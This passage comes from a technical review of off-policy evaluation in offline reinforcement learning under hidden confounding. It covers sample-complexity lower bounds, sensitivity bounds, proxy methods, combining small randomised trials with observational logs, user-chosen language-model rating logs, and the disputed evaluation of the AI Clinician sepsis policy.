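A class containing only the zero function would be complete here. Adding the single function with values 1 and 2 breaks completeness, and allowing a separate value for each state restores it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that, in general, a richer class can violate completeness more severely. Using a bigger model, the usual remedy for approximation error, can therefore make this problem worse. Steier adds that analysts can rarely check completeness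 in practice.

If completeness holds and C is bounded, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the horizon, C and the desired precision, and logarithmically with the size of the class. Two results show that realizability and good coverage are not enough on their own, as researchers had long hoped they would be.

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that every policy's Q function is a linear combination of d known features and that the data vary as much as possible in every direction of the feature space. Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares works well for a single decision. For H decisions, they prove that any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. With ten features, (d/2)^H is about 10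 million for 10 decisions and 95 trillion for 20. Their hard cases need only two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H. The noise is in the rewards in one case and in the transitions in another, so errors in learning either can grow geometrically.

Foster and colleagues show that estimation can require many samples even when the data cover the states, which is a stronger condition than covering the features. In their construction, C is at most 16, and the class contains two candidate functions, which between them include the Q function of every policy. Any algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to S^(1/3), where S is the number of states. A record with 40 yes-or-no measurements has about a trillion possible states, and the cube root of that is about 10,000. The difficulty arises with as few as three decisions.

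The cause is over-coverage, Foster and colleagues' term for data that include states no policy can reach. Patterns in those states mislead the analyst about the states that matter. If the data must come from actual policies, the requirement becomes the smallest of three quantities: roughly S^(1/3), an exponential in C, and an exponential in the effective horizon. Their theorems are stated for learning a good policy, but the construction extends to evaluation.

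According to Wang and colleagues, estimating a policy's value with a feasible amount of data requires either a behaviour policy close to the evaluation policy or stronger knowledge about the functions than realizability. Hidden confounding does not remove this requirement.

### What more data does to a bound

More data makes the two ends of a sensitivity bound more precise without bringing them together. For always treating in the antibiotics example, with Λ = 4, extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives:

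| Patients | Range including sampling error | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.458 to 0.886 | 0.427 |
| 100,000 | 0.485 to 0.865 | 0.380 |
| Unlimited | 0.4875 to 0.8625 | 0.375 |

Using a hundred times as many patients narrows the range by about 11%, and unlimited data beyond that could narrow it by little more than 1%. After a few thousand records, an analyst gains more from evidence that supports a smaller Λ than from more records. At Λ = 2, the range would be 0.165 wide with unlimited data.

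For several decisions, Bruns-Smith and Zhou give a sample guarantee for robust fitted-Q iteration, the version of their method that learns a policy. It concerns the robust Bellman error, the average squared gap between each fitted function and the worst-case target it should equal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the class is complete, this error is at most of order

H² × log(H × |Q| × |Z| / δ) / n,

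where |Q| and |Z| are the numbers of candidate functions for the values and for the quantile cutoffs. The learned policy's worst-case value then falls short of the best possible by at most 2H√(C × Bellman error). The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and for a fixed shortfall the number of episodes grows in proportion to C × H⁴. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16.

The constants make the guarantee very conservative. With five decisions, C = 2, a million candidates in each class and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.5, out of a maximum reward of 5, would take about 12.5 million episodes, even without the smaller remainder terms. In the earlier four-decision simulation, a data set of size 5,000 was enough to almost always choose the right action. The formula is more useful for seeing how the data requirement scales than for planning a study.

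The guarantee also needs a form of completeness that is harder to satisfy than the usual one. The function class must contain the worst-case targets, which depend on the lowest share of outcomes as well as on the average. If the spread of outcomes varies with the state in a complicated way, a linear class can contain every average but not every worst-case target. The analysis also treats the behaviour policy as known, so it doesn't account for errors in estimating that policy.

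Orthogonalisation allows a much less accurate estimate of the cutoff. With the correction, only the square of the cutoff's error affects the Q function, so the error has to shrink only slightly faster than n^(−1/4) for that effect to be negligible next to ordinary sampling error. At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, whereas a method without the correction would need an accuracy of about n^(−1/2), or 0.01. Flexible regressions can often achieve the n^(−1/4) rate but not the n^(−1/2) rate.

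### Why weak proxies need so much data

Bridge functions give a single value instead of a range, but they require undoing the noise in the proxies. This problem can be ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the data produce large errors in the solution.

A binary proxy shows how this works. Let W match the hidden variable U with probability q, whichever value U takes, and let p be the share of patients with U = 1. The share with W = 1 is then

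P(W = 1) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p,

so the analyst recovers p from

p = [P(W = 1) − (1 − q)] / (2q − 1).

The division magnifies any error in the observed share by 1/(2q − 1). For p = 0.5 and 1,000 patients, the results are as follows:

| Reliability q | Error magnified by | Standard error of p | Sample needed, relative to seeing U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.020 | 1.6 |
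| 0.6 | 5 | 0.079 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.158 | 100 |

The same factor, 1/(2q − 1), appears in the bridge. The true success rates for the two values of U differ by 0.6, so the bridge values must differ by 0.6/(2q − 1). This difference is 0.75 when the reliability q is 0.9, 3 when it is 0.6, and 6 when it is 0.55.

The table is for a single proxy whose reliability is known. The method for removing confounding uses two noisy proxies and must estimate their relationship from the same records, so the number of records it needs rises faster as reliability falls. Lowering the reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 multiplies the required sample by 16 in the table, but by more than 100 in the earlier calculation with the ambulance crew's note and the laboratory test.

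Continuous measurements make the problem worse. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (Miao, Qi and Zhang, 2022) measures ill-posedness by a ratio τ. For a function h of the outcome-side proxy, the ratio is the typical size of h divided by the typical size of its average given the action-side proxy, the action and the recorded state, and τ is the largest such ratio in the class of functions considered. For the binary proxy, τ would be 1/(2q − 1) if the other proxy revealed U perfectly and both values of U were equally common.

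A function that oscillates rapidly with a continuous test result averages to almost zero, so the data barely show whether the bridge contains such an oscillation. A richer class includes more of these functions and has a larger τ. The analyst must therefore choose between a small class that may not contain the bridge and a large one in which noise obscures it.

The effect on the rate can be large. For functions with a smoothness index of 2, the error in Miao and colleagues' bound shrinks as n^(−0.4), apart from logarithms, if τ stays bounded, and halving it takes 5.7 times as much data. If information about the finer details of the bridge fades at a moderate rate (an exponent of 0.75 in their notation), the error shrinks as n^(−0.2), and halving it takes 32 times as much. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as much. Miao and colleagues also consider severe cases, in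 which the information fades exponentially and convergence is slower still. They warn that estimates of the bridge may then converge too slowly to justify the confidence intervals that Bennett and Kallus, and Shi and colleagues, derived for their estimators.

With several decisions, an error in one step's bridge enters the target for the bridge at the step before. Miao and colleagues separate the difficulty of solving each step's equation from the amplification of errors passed between steps. Errors from solving the equations add up over the steps, while the amplification factors multiply. Amplification by 1.2 at every step would again mean a factor of 38 after 20 steps. Their bound grows only as H^(7/2) because they assume that the amplification factors approach 1 quickly enough for the product to stay bounded. They give reasons to expect this when the recorded history serves as the action-side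 proxy and the policy does not change over time, but the result depends heavily on the assumption. They also require coverage, realizability and a version of Bellman completeness for the bridges.

### Finite-sample rates with confounding

Shi and colleagues prove a bound for a process that continues indefinitely with discount factor γ. Their behaviour policy sees the hidden state. The error of the estimator based on the value bridge is at most proportional to

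[1/(1 − γ)] × √E[q(Z, A)²] × √(log(N/δ)/n),

where q is the weight bridge and N counts the pairs of candidate functions. The first factor acts as the horizon, and equals 20 for γ = 0.95. A further factor depends on the largest value the candidate functions can take. The sample size n counts individual transitions, which the proof treats as independent draws, although transitions from one patient are usually related.

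Ill-posedness increases this bound by making the bridge values larger. With the correct weights of 1.25 and 5 in the antibiotics example, the sum of the squared weights, divided by the total number of patients, is 3.1. For the weight bridge, this figure is 4.1 when the proxies have reliability 0.9. At reliability 0.6, the bridge takes the values −6.25 and 12.5, and the figure is 45. The required sample size is proportional to this figure, so lowering the reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 increases the required sample size about 11-fold through this factor alone. The outcome bridge's values also grow, which increases it further.

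Shi and colleagues give two sets of conditions on the function classes. The first requires the class for the value bridge to be realizable and the opposing player's class in the minimax game to contain every possible violation of the bridge equation, which is a form of completeness. The second doesn't require completeness, but the opposing player's class must contain a weight bridge, and the class for the value bridge must still contain a value bridge. This is consistent with the result of Foster and colleagues, whose analyst has candidate functions for the values but none for the weights. Specifying a correct class of weights requires additional knowledge, and with a hidden confounder, that knowledge is about a function that nobody can compute directly.

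*Breaking the Order Barrier* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a sharper dependence on the horizon for episodes of fixed length with finitely many observations and actions. Its rank conditions on the observation matrices require the observations to carry enough information about the hidden states.

| Setting | Error in the policy value grows as |
|---|---|
| Rank conditions only, leaving out O and A | H^1.5 / √n |
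| With a limit on concentrability, leaving out O and A | H / √n |
| Policy uses only the current observation | H√(OA) / √n |
| Policy uses the full history | H(OA)^(H/2) / √n |

The third rate matches the best possible rate for fully observed processes with finitely many states. Confounding therefore need not change how the required data scale with the horizon or the number of observations, as long as the policy has no memory and the rank conditions are far from failing. Weak proxies must then increase the data needed through the constant factor.

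To put the last two rates into numbers, assume that the constant in front is 1, which is a guess made only for illustration. Suppose each decision has two possible observations and two actions, and the analyst tolerates an error of 0.05 per decision, or 0.05H in total. The number of episodes is then 400 × 4 for a policy without memory and 400 × 4^H for one that uses the full history:

| Decisions | Policy uses the current observation | Policy uses the full history |
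|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 419 million |

The entries in the middle column stay constant because the tolerated error grows with the horizon. If the total error were fixed, they would grow as H². If the true constant were 3, every entry would be nine times as large. With ten possible observations and eight actions, the entries for five decisions would be 32,000 and 1.3 trillion.

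### Policies that use the whole history

Hidden states increase the amount of data that evaluation needs, even if the behaviour policy never responded to them. *Off-policy evaluation in partially observed Markov decision processes under sequential ignorability* (2023) studies the long-run average reward in this setting, using importance weights that cover only part of the history. The estimate's error shrinks as a power of the number of observations, and that power depends on how much the two policies overlap and how quickly the influence of past states fades. No method can do better under the same assumptions, and the problem is strictly harder than in a fully observed process.

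Zhang and Jiang also assume no confounding, so their behaviour policy may use the recorded observations and actions but not the hidden state. Their negative result concerns model-free methods, which they define as methods that use the evaluation policy's action probabilities only for histories in the data. Importance sampling and FQE both qualify.

The proof uses only coin tosses. In a version with treatments, a fair coin decides whether the patient is treated at each of H decisions. Only the last decision affects the reward, which is 1 if the patient is treated and 0 otherwise. Two policies both keep treating until the last decision as long as no dose has been missed. One then treats and the other does not, so their values are 1 and 0. If any dose has been missed, the two policies act identically. An analyst who sees the policies' choices only on recorded histories can therefore tell them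 apart only if some patient received every earlier dose, which happens on average once in 2^(H−1) episodes, or about once in 524,000 for 20 decisions. This is true even if the analyst knows the process perfectly.

A model-based method escapes by simulating the policy on histories that nobody recorded. Zhang and Jiang choose the candidate model that makes the recorded episodes most likely and run the policy in it. They prove that the error is at most of order

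H² × K² × C × √(log(|M|/δ)/n),

where |M| is the number of candidate models. K measures how poorly the observations reveal the hidden state, and C measures how much worse the model's errors are under the new policy than in the data. For a fixed error, the number of episodes grows as H⁴ instead of 2^H. The guarantee holds if each observation carries enough information about the current hidden state, or if later observations do and the behaviour policy has no memory. Jajoo's later exponential lower bound covers the remaining case, in which the behaviour policy has memory and only later observations reveal the state.

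The guarantee can fail if the candidate models have the wrong number of hidden states, even when one of them predicts every observation correctly. Zhang and Jiang construct two such models that differ only after one sequence of H − 1 actions. Until that sequence appears in the data, both models fit equally well, but one gives the wrong value.

The negative result also holds for confounded records, because a clinician who can see the hidden state may still choose actions by coin toss. An analyst who cannot rule that out needs the same exponential amount of data with any model-free method. The positive results do not carry over, because they require that the action probabilities given the recorded history are known and that the actions carry no further information about the hidden state.

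Evaluating a policy with memory may still take a manageable amount of data if the policy does not react to every detail of the past. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, group histories that lead to similar beliefs, meaning similar probabilities for each value of the hidden state. In the worst case, the usual coverage requirement grows as (OA)^H for O observations, A actions and H decisions, because every history counts separately. If the policy acts similarly on similar beliefs and its value also changes gradually with the belief, the data need to cover only the groups. In a second analysis, for processes and policies where the effect of the distant past fades, the exponent falls from H to the length of a recent window. With two observations and two actions, a window of two decisions gives 16 combinations, compared with about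 a million for ten decisions. Zhu and Lu apply the idea to methods for unconfounded records, and note that the constants that measure stability could be exponentially large for some policies.

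## Can a small randomised experiment measure or remove the hidden bias?

A hospital that could randomise enough patients could measure a new rule's value directly, without its old records. Most can run only a small trial or must use one run elsewhere. In *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018) imagine a Californian health organisation that has extensive records of its own patients and data from a much smaller Swiss trial, run several years earlier. A small trial can show that estimates from the records are biased, set a lower bound on the strength of the confounding, or correct a model fitted to the records.

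Suppose that in the antibiotics example a coin toss assigns 100 new patients to immediate antibiotics and 100 to waiting. About 60 patients in each group recover, so the estimated effect of antibiotics from the trial is zero, with a standard error of 0.07. The estimate from the log of 1,000 patients is 0.78 − 0.42 = 0.36.

### Testing whether the log is wrong

The simplest test divides the gap between the two estimates by its standard error. Here the ratio is 0.36 / 0.075 = 4.8, far above the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

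Armendariz and Huber (2026), in *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies*, point out that besides confounding, a mismatch between the trial and the log can also arise because the treatment works differently in the two populations. They suggest comparing several trials first. If the effects agree across trials after adjustment for the recorded variables, a later mismatch with the log is stronger evidence of confounding. *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (2026) lists further differences between trials and routine care, including eligibility criteria, treatment definitions and length of follow-up. Most methods that combine the two sources assume transportability, meaning that patients with the same recorded variables benefit equally, on average, in the trial and in the log.

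Agreement between the trial and the log is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the log's estimate of the benefit were 0.1 too high, a 200-patient trial would fail to detect the error about 70% of the time, however large the log. Errors can also cancel in the overall average, for example if the log's estimate were 0.2 too high for women and 0.2 too low for men.

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups*, compare the experiment with the log within subgroups. Their test allows for some bias, because otherwise a large enough study would fail it over a bias too small to affect any decision. They use the test to derive a lower bound on the largest bias in any subgroup, and they discard the log's conclusion if that bound exceeds the bias needed to explain the conclusion away.

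Logs seem to fail such comparisons more often in some fields than in others. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, cites a review of medical studies from 1985 to 1998 that found little systematic difference between observational and randomised results. In advertising, the usual observational methods often failed to recover the true effect. Where no trial exists, some tests compare several observational studies with each other. These tests rely on assumptions that *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) briefly surveys.

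### The least confounding that fits both sources

A mismatch can also give a lower bound on Λ, the limit on how far a hidden variable shifts the odds of treatment from their average. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, start at Λ = 1 and compute the range of effects consistent with the log at that value. If the trial's estimate lies outside this range by more than sampling error can explain, they reject that Λ and try a larger one. The first value they do not reject is the lower bound. In large samples, it exceeds the true Λ no more often than the chosen error rate, such as 5%.

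For the antibiotics example, the limits below assume a very large log and a trial that finds exactly no effect:

| Patients in the trial | Lower limit on Λ |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.84 |
| 2,000 | 2.36 |
| 20,000 | 2.55 |
| Unlimited | 2.64 |

The true Λ is 4, but no trial of this kind could show that, because a Λ of 2.64 is enough to explain the results if the hidden variable predicts recovery perfectly. De Bartolomeis and colleagues show that the limit reaches the true value if the hidden variable is the patient's pair of potential outcomes, but stays at 1 if the hidden variable is unrelated to the outcomes, however strongly it drives treatment.

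De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative's conflicting results on hormone replacement therapy. Researchers later traced much of the conflict to how long a woman had already been taking hormones. De Bartolomeis and colleagues hid that variable and compared the lower limit on confounding strength with the break-even value, the strength at which one can no longer tell from the log whether the therapy helps or harms.

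| Outcome and women included | Break-even Λ | Lower limit on Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, up to 20 years of earlier use | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease, no earlier use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke, up to 20 years of earlier use | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke, no earlier use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

The lower limit exceeds the break-even value in every row except heart disease among women with no earlier use. A test for any confounding would have rejected all four analyses. The result for stroke fits the view of some experts that other hidden factors remain. But the one favourable result depends on a difference of 0.008 between two estimates, and with a break-even value of 1.017, almost any hidden influence would overturn the finding anyway.

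### Why the trial gives no upper limit

An upper limit on Λ would be more useful, because it would guarantee that the true value lies within the computed range. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that a trial cannot provide one without further assumptions. Their theorem concerns effects that vary with continuous measurements such as age or blood pressure. The log's bias could spike within a range of blood pressures so narrow that the trial probably enrolled nobody in it. The trial data would then be almost the same with or without the spike, so no test can reliably confirm that it is absent. A valid confidence interval for Λ must therefore almost always extend to the largest possible value.

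The theorem has no bearing on the average effect among the kinds of patients in the trial, because a narrow spike barely changes an average. It matters when an analyst wants to use the log for individual patients. De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that the confounding could be arbitrarily strong for patients unlike any in the trial.

The theorem does not apply if the bias is assumed to change gradually. Fawkes and colleagues model the bias as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that here favours smooth ones. Even in two simulations that drew the bias from such a process, their 95% intervals contained the true effect only 79% and 83% of the time. They also derive separate bounds with a formal guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the same model being correct.

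### Correcting a model fitted to the log

Kallus and colleagues assume that the bias has a simple form, even if the treatment effect does not. Let ω(x) be the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated patients with recorded variables x in the log, and let τ(x) be the true effect. The correction needed is η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x). Their method learns it from the trial:

1. Fit an estimate ω̂(x) to the log with any standard method for estimating effects.
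2. For each trial patient, compute Y* = Y/e if treated and Y* = −Y/(1 − e) if untreated, where Y is the outcome and e is the trial's probability of treatment. The average of Y* among patients with variables x is τ(x).
3. Find the coefficients θ̂ that minimise the sum of (Y* − ω̂(x) − θᵀx)² over the trial patients.
4. Report τ̂(x) = ω̂(x) + θ̂ᵀx, including for patients of a kind that the trial did not enrol.

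The method assumes that η(x) is linear, with η(x) = θᵀx for some fixed θ. This is weaker than assuming no confounding, which is the special case θ = 0. If transportability also holds, the squared error of τ̂ shrinks to zero at a rate set by the error in ω̂ and a term proportional to 1/n. The log must cover the kinds of patients in the trial, and the trial patients must vary enough to determine every coefficient in θ.

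The antibiotics example has no recorded variables, so the correction is a single constant. The trial's average Y* is 0 and the log's estimate is 0.36, so the correction is −0.36. The corrected effect is 0, which is the trial's own estimate, so including the log made no difference. The log helps only when the effect varies among patients in a complicated way that can be estimated from the large sample, while the bias varies simply enough to be estimated from the small trial.

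Outside the trial's range, the correction depends entirely on the assumed form of the bias. Suppose a severity score runs from 0 to 1 and the trial enrolled only patients with scores up to 0.5. If the benefit estimated from the log is too high by 0.2 at a score of 0 and by 0.3 at 0.5, a linear correction subtracts 0.4 at a score of 1. If the bias actually levels off at 0.3, the corrected benefit for the sickest patients is too low by 0.1, and a larger trial with the same enrolment limit would not reveal the error.

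Kallus and colleagues tested the method on a Tennessee school experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They used between 10% and 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils as the trial. They turned the remaining pupils into a confounded log by removing the higher-scoring half of those in small classes and hiding the variable for the type of area. The corrected estimates were consistently closer to the experimental benchmark than estimates from either source alone. But the same deletion rule applied in every type of area, so the bias learned from rural and inner-city pupils probably carried over to the others better than it would in ordinary records.

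### What later methods changed

Some later methods relax the linear form. According to Armendariz and Huber, Yang and colleagues (2020) estimated the effect and the bias jointly, and Wu and Yang (2022) used flexible machine learning for both. Fawkes and colleagues point out that extrapolating beyond the trial still requires a bias function that the trial determines uniquely. Mao and Cui (2026), in *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding*, let outcomes differ between the trial and the log even among patients with the same recorded variables. They anchor the estimate to the trial, bound hidden confounding in the log with a Rosenbaum-type parameter that the analyst must again supply, and choose the correction with the smallest worst-case error.

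Other methods choose how much weight to give the log without modelling its bias. One from 2023 tests whether the log and the trial conflict, uses only the trial if they do, and pools them otherwise. A bias is hard to handle this way when it is large enough to matter but too small to detect.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Experimental and Historical Data for Policy Evaluation*, analyse this case for a weighted average that gives the trial-only estimate weight w and an estimate using the older data weight 1 − w. If the second estimate has bias b, negligible sampling error and no correlation with the first, the best weight is

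w = b² / (b² + σ²),

where σ is the standard error of the trial's estimate. For the antibiotics log, b = 0.36 and σ = 0.07, so the trial should get 96% of the weight. If b were 0.07, the two would deserve equal weight. The analyst has to estimate b from the same small trial, though, and an estimate that happens to be too low puts too much weight on the biased source. Li and colleagues therefore add a margin for sampling error to the estimated size of the bias before computing the weight.

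They extended this method to sequences of decisions, which most earlier work on combining data sources had not covered. In a simulator built from ride-hailing data, with 30 days of experiment and 24 decisions a day, the error of the cautious version rose only slightly as the bias grew, while the errors of the other weighted estimates rose sharply. When the bias was very small, the cautious version lost some precision. Their confidence interval uses only the variance of the weighted estimate, so it doesn't account for any bias that remains under the chosen weight.

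### Language-model logs in which users choose the model

Companies that offer several language models collect large logs of user ratings, but users often choose the model they rate. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates the result favourably. The antibiotics table fits this setting if U = 1 means a lenient user, action 1 means choosing the first model and success means a good rating. The first model then gets good ratings 78% of the time and the second 42%, although each would get 60% if everyone used it.

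Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources: the log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on stored prompts. Let x be the prompt with its context, a the model, m the output and Y the rating. The value of model a for context x is

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, m)], averaged over the outputs m that model a produces for x,

where r*(x, m) is the average rating of output m for context x in the experiment.

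The simulator shows what each model would write, and the experiment measures how users in general would rate it. Because users in the experiment did not choose their model, those who see a given output are representative of all users with that context. In the log, people who see that output are disproportionately those who wanted the kind of model that tends to write it. Suppose randomly assigned users approve of 70% of concise summaries and 50% of long ones. If replays show that the first model writes concisely 90% of the time and the second 30%, the first model's value is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the second's is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56.

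This works only if the simulator reproduces the models' real behaviour and the experiment includes outputs like those the simulator generates. The model must affect the rating only through its output, and the hidden user state must not affect the output once the context and model are fixed. The last condition fails in multi-turn conversations, because what users type next depends on their hidden preferences and changes what the model writes. It also fails if the product gives the model personal information that the stored context omits. Averaging the values over contexts also requires the experiment's contexts to represent the target population.

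Randomised ratings would identify the value of each model in the experiment even without replays, since we could average each model's ratings. But replays make better use of scarce ratings, because a rating of one concise summary helps estimate the value of every model that writes similar ones.

The formula does not use the log, so confounding in the log cannot invalidate the identification result. The log can still make the estimates less noisy. An analyst might use it to learn which features of a text predict ratings, fit a first model to it and correct that model with the experiment, or pool the two data sets with a weight chosen by predictive accuracy on the randomised ratings. With finite data, each of these methods can reduce variance but add some bias.

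Jin and Syrgkanis compared such methods on 48 news articles, using one stored summary of each article from each of 20 models. A language model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated user types weighted these qualities differently. They also simulated the logging and the randomisation by resampling the stored summaries. Regret is the average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best model for an article and the one the method recommends.

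| Method | 2,000 logged, 20 randomised | 2,000 logged, 200 randomised | 20,000 logged, 20 randomised | 20,000 logged, 200 randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Log with correction | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |

With 2,000 logged records, the regret from using experimental data alone falls from 0.0170 to 0.0121 as the randomised ratings increase from 20 to 200. The best method that uses the log stays at 0.0128. So the log helps when randomised ratings are very scarce, but is unnecessary once there are a few hundred.

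The advantage of 0.0007 at 200 ratings is too small to be strong evidence. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 ratings is 0.0170 in one column and 0.0140 in another, presumably by chance. The uncorrected log also did about as well as any method that used it, so the simulated confounding rarely changed which model looked best. When Jin and Syrgkanis made the ratings depend more sharply on each user type's favourite qualities, average regret rose to 0.038 for the experiment alone, 0.042 for pooling and 0.048 for the log alone.

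Estimating a model's value is a different task from picking the best model. With 20,000 logged records and 100 to 800 randomised ratings, the typical error in a model's average value was 0.084 using the experiment alone, 0.048 using the log alone, and 0.020 using a method that learned text features from the log and fitted the ratings from the experiment. But with 20 randomised ratings, that method had the highest regret of all the methods when picking a model, at 0.033 or more.

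*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) addresses the related problem of evaluating a new language model from a few human ratings of an older model's outputs. The method gives more weight to rated outputs that resemble the new model's. It assumes that a rating depends only on the prompt and response, so it corrects for differences between the models' outputs but not for confounding by hidden user preferences.

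### Choosing Λ without an experiment

When there is no trial, analysts usually begin with expert judgement. Experts find it easier to judge probabilities than odds ratios. In the antibiotics example, clinicians treat half of all patients, so the break-even value of 2.64 corresponds to treating some patients 73% of the time and others with identical records 27% of the time. An analyst can ask clinicians whether anything they notice at the bedside but do not record could change the chance of treatment that much.

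If clinicians answer "yes" and give an example, that is good evidence that Λ is at least that large. A "no" is weaker evidence, because clinicians may not know what sways them or their colleagues. Experts can also overlook a variable for a long time. Epidemiologists disagreed for years about the hormone studies before they identified the length of earlier use as a strong confounder.

The second method uses the benchmark that Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest, which is how much the odds of treatment change when the analyst hides a recorded variable. Suppose the hospital also records diabetes, which half of its patients have, and clinicians treat 70% of patients with diabetes and 30% of those without. Hiding diabetes changes the odds from 2.33 for patients with diabetes and 0.43 for those without to 1 for everyone, a factor of 2.33 in both cases. With Λ set to 2.33, the range for always treating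 in the original example is 0.63 to 0.84, which excludes the true value of 0.6.

The benchmark can also be too low because recorded variables can carry the same information. If the records contain two nearly identical measures of kidney function, hiding either one barely changes the odds, but hiding both might change them greatly. The relevant figure is the largest shift in the odds for any patient, which is also the most sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities.

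A confounding strength calibrated from the records alone cannot give an upper limit on the true strength, however much the calibration is refined. The hospital where clinicians toss a coin has the same records as the one where they respond to a hidden complication, so the method must return the same number for both, although Λ is 1 at the first and 4 at the second. De Bartolomeis and colleagues likewise note that the true strength can differ arbitrarily from the calibrated one, even with infinite data.

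Knowing how decisions are made can set an upper limit on Λ. If software made a random half of the treatment decisions by coin toss, every patient would have between a 25% and a 75% chance of treatment, whatever the clinicians noticed. With an overall treatment rate of 50%, Λ could not exceed 3. If the software also recorded which decisions it had made, those decisions would be a randomised experiment.

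## What has happened on real medical records?

Researchers who test an estimator on simulated patients can compare its estimate with the policy's true value. With hospital records, they can do this only if someone has also tried the policy on patients. None of the studies below had such a trial, so the researchers could only check whether their estimates agreed with other evidence.

### The AI Clinician

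The best-known case is a sepsis policy published in 2018. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They used each patient's measurements to assign every four-hour period of care to one of 750 states. The 25 possible actions combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressor. The reward was +100 for survival and -100 for death. The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians had given.

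They evaluated it on 79,073 admissions from other hospitals with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight of the episodes. The median estimate was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's. That comparison can also be confounded, because patients who are easy to treat may be more likely both to get the usual dose and to survive.

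The estimate of 84.5 is hard to trust. The model discounted rewards by 1% per four-hour step, so a survivor with a full 72-hour record contributes 84.3 points. Depending on how long the episodes were, an estimate of 84.5 implies that between 0% and 8% of patients would die, whereas 16% of these patients died in hospital. When the team repeated the estimate on random resamples of the data, the lower quartile was also 84.3. This would be expected if a few survivors with full records received nearly all the weight in many resamples.

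Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to another odd result. The original team had built 500 versions of its model, and in most of them it estimated a higher value for a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives either drug, than for the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues attributed this to importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to an episode in which the policy and the clinicians disagree. If a policy differs from the clinicians in the hardest cases, the deaths in those cases therefore barely lower its estimated value.

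Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the zero-drug estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They added that their own policy could not simply have inherited this bias, because it gives more vasopressor than the clinicians did.

The reply attributes the odd result to a kind of selection that importance weights are supposed to correct. If the 750 states captured how ill patients were, and the data were plentiful, the few very ill patients who went untreated would get large weights to represent the very ill patients who were treated. The zero-drug policy is a useful test because doctors are fairly confident that withholding all fluids and vasopressors from patients with sepsis should not beat treating them. An estimator that ranks it above treatment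 has failed, whether from hidden confounding, poor overlap or too few matching episodes. The high vasopressor doses show that the learned policy doesn't merely favour inaction, but they don't rule out other biases.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to re-create the system, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both drugs. The best learned policy again looked better than the clinicians, with an implied mortality of about 30% instead of 40%. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the re-creation used a different model and a small, unrepresentative group, and that one patient proves nothing. They added that the patient's clinicians had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, probably because of "external factors". Such factors would be unobserved confounders if they also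 affected survival.

To defend their model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy and found a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. A confounded model can also match the observed rate. For example, a model fitted to the antibiotics records would reproduce the overall success rate of 60% and still predict 78% success if everyone were treated.

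The four-hour steps can create confounding even when the original records contain the relevant measurement. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and who recovers after receiving a vasopressor, all within one step. The summary of that step may show a vasopressor and normal blood pressure, but not the low pressure that prompted the treatment. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) treats this kind of preprocessing as a safety problem in its own right.

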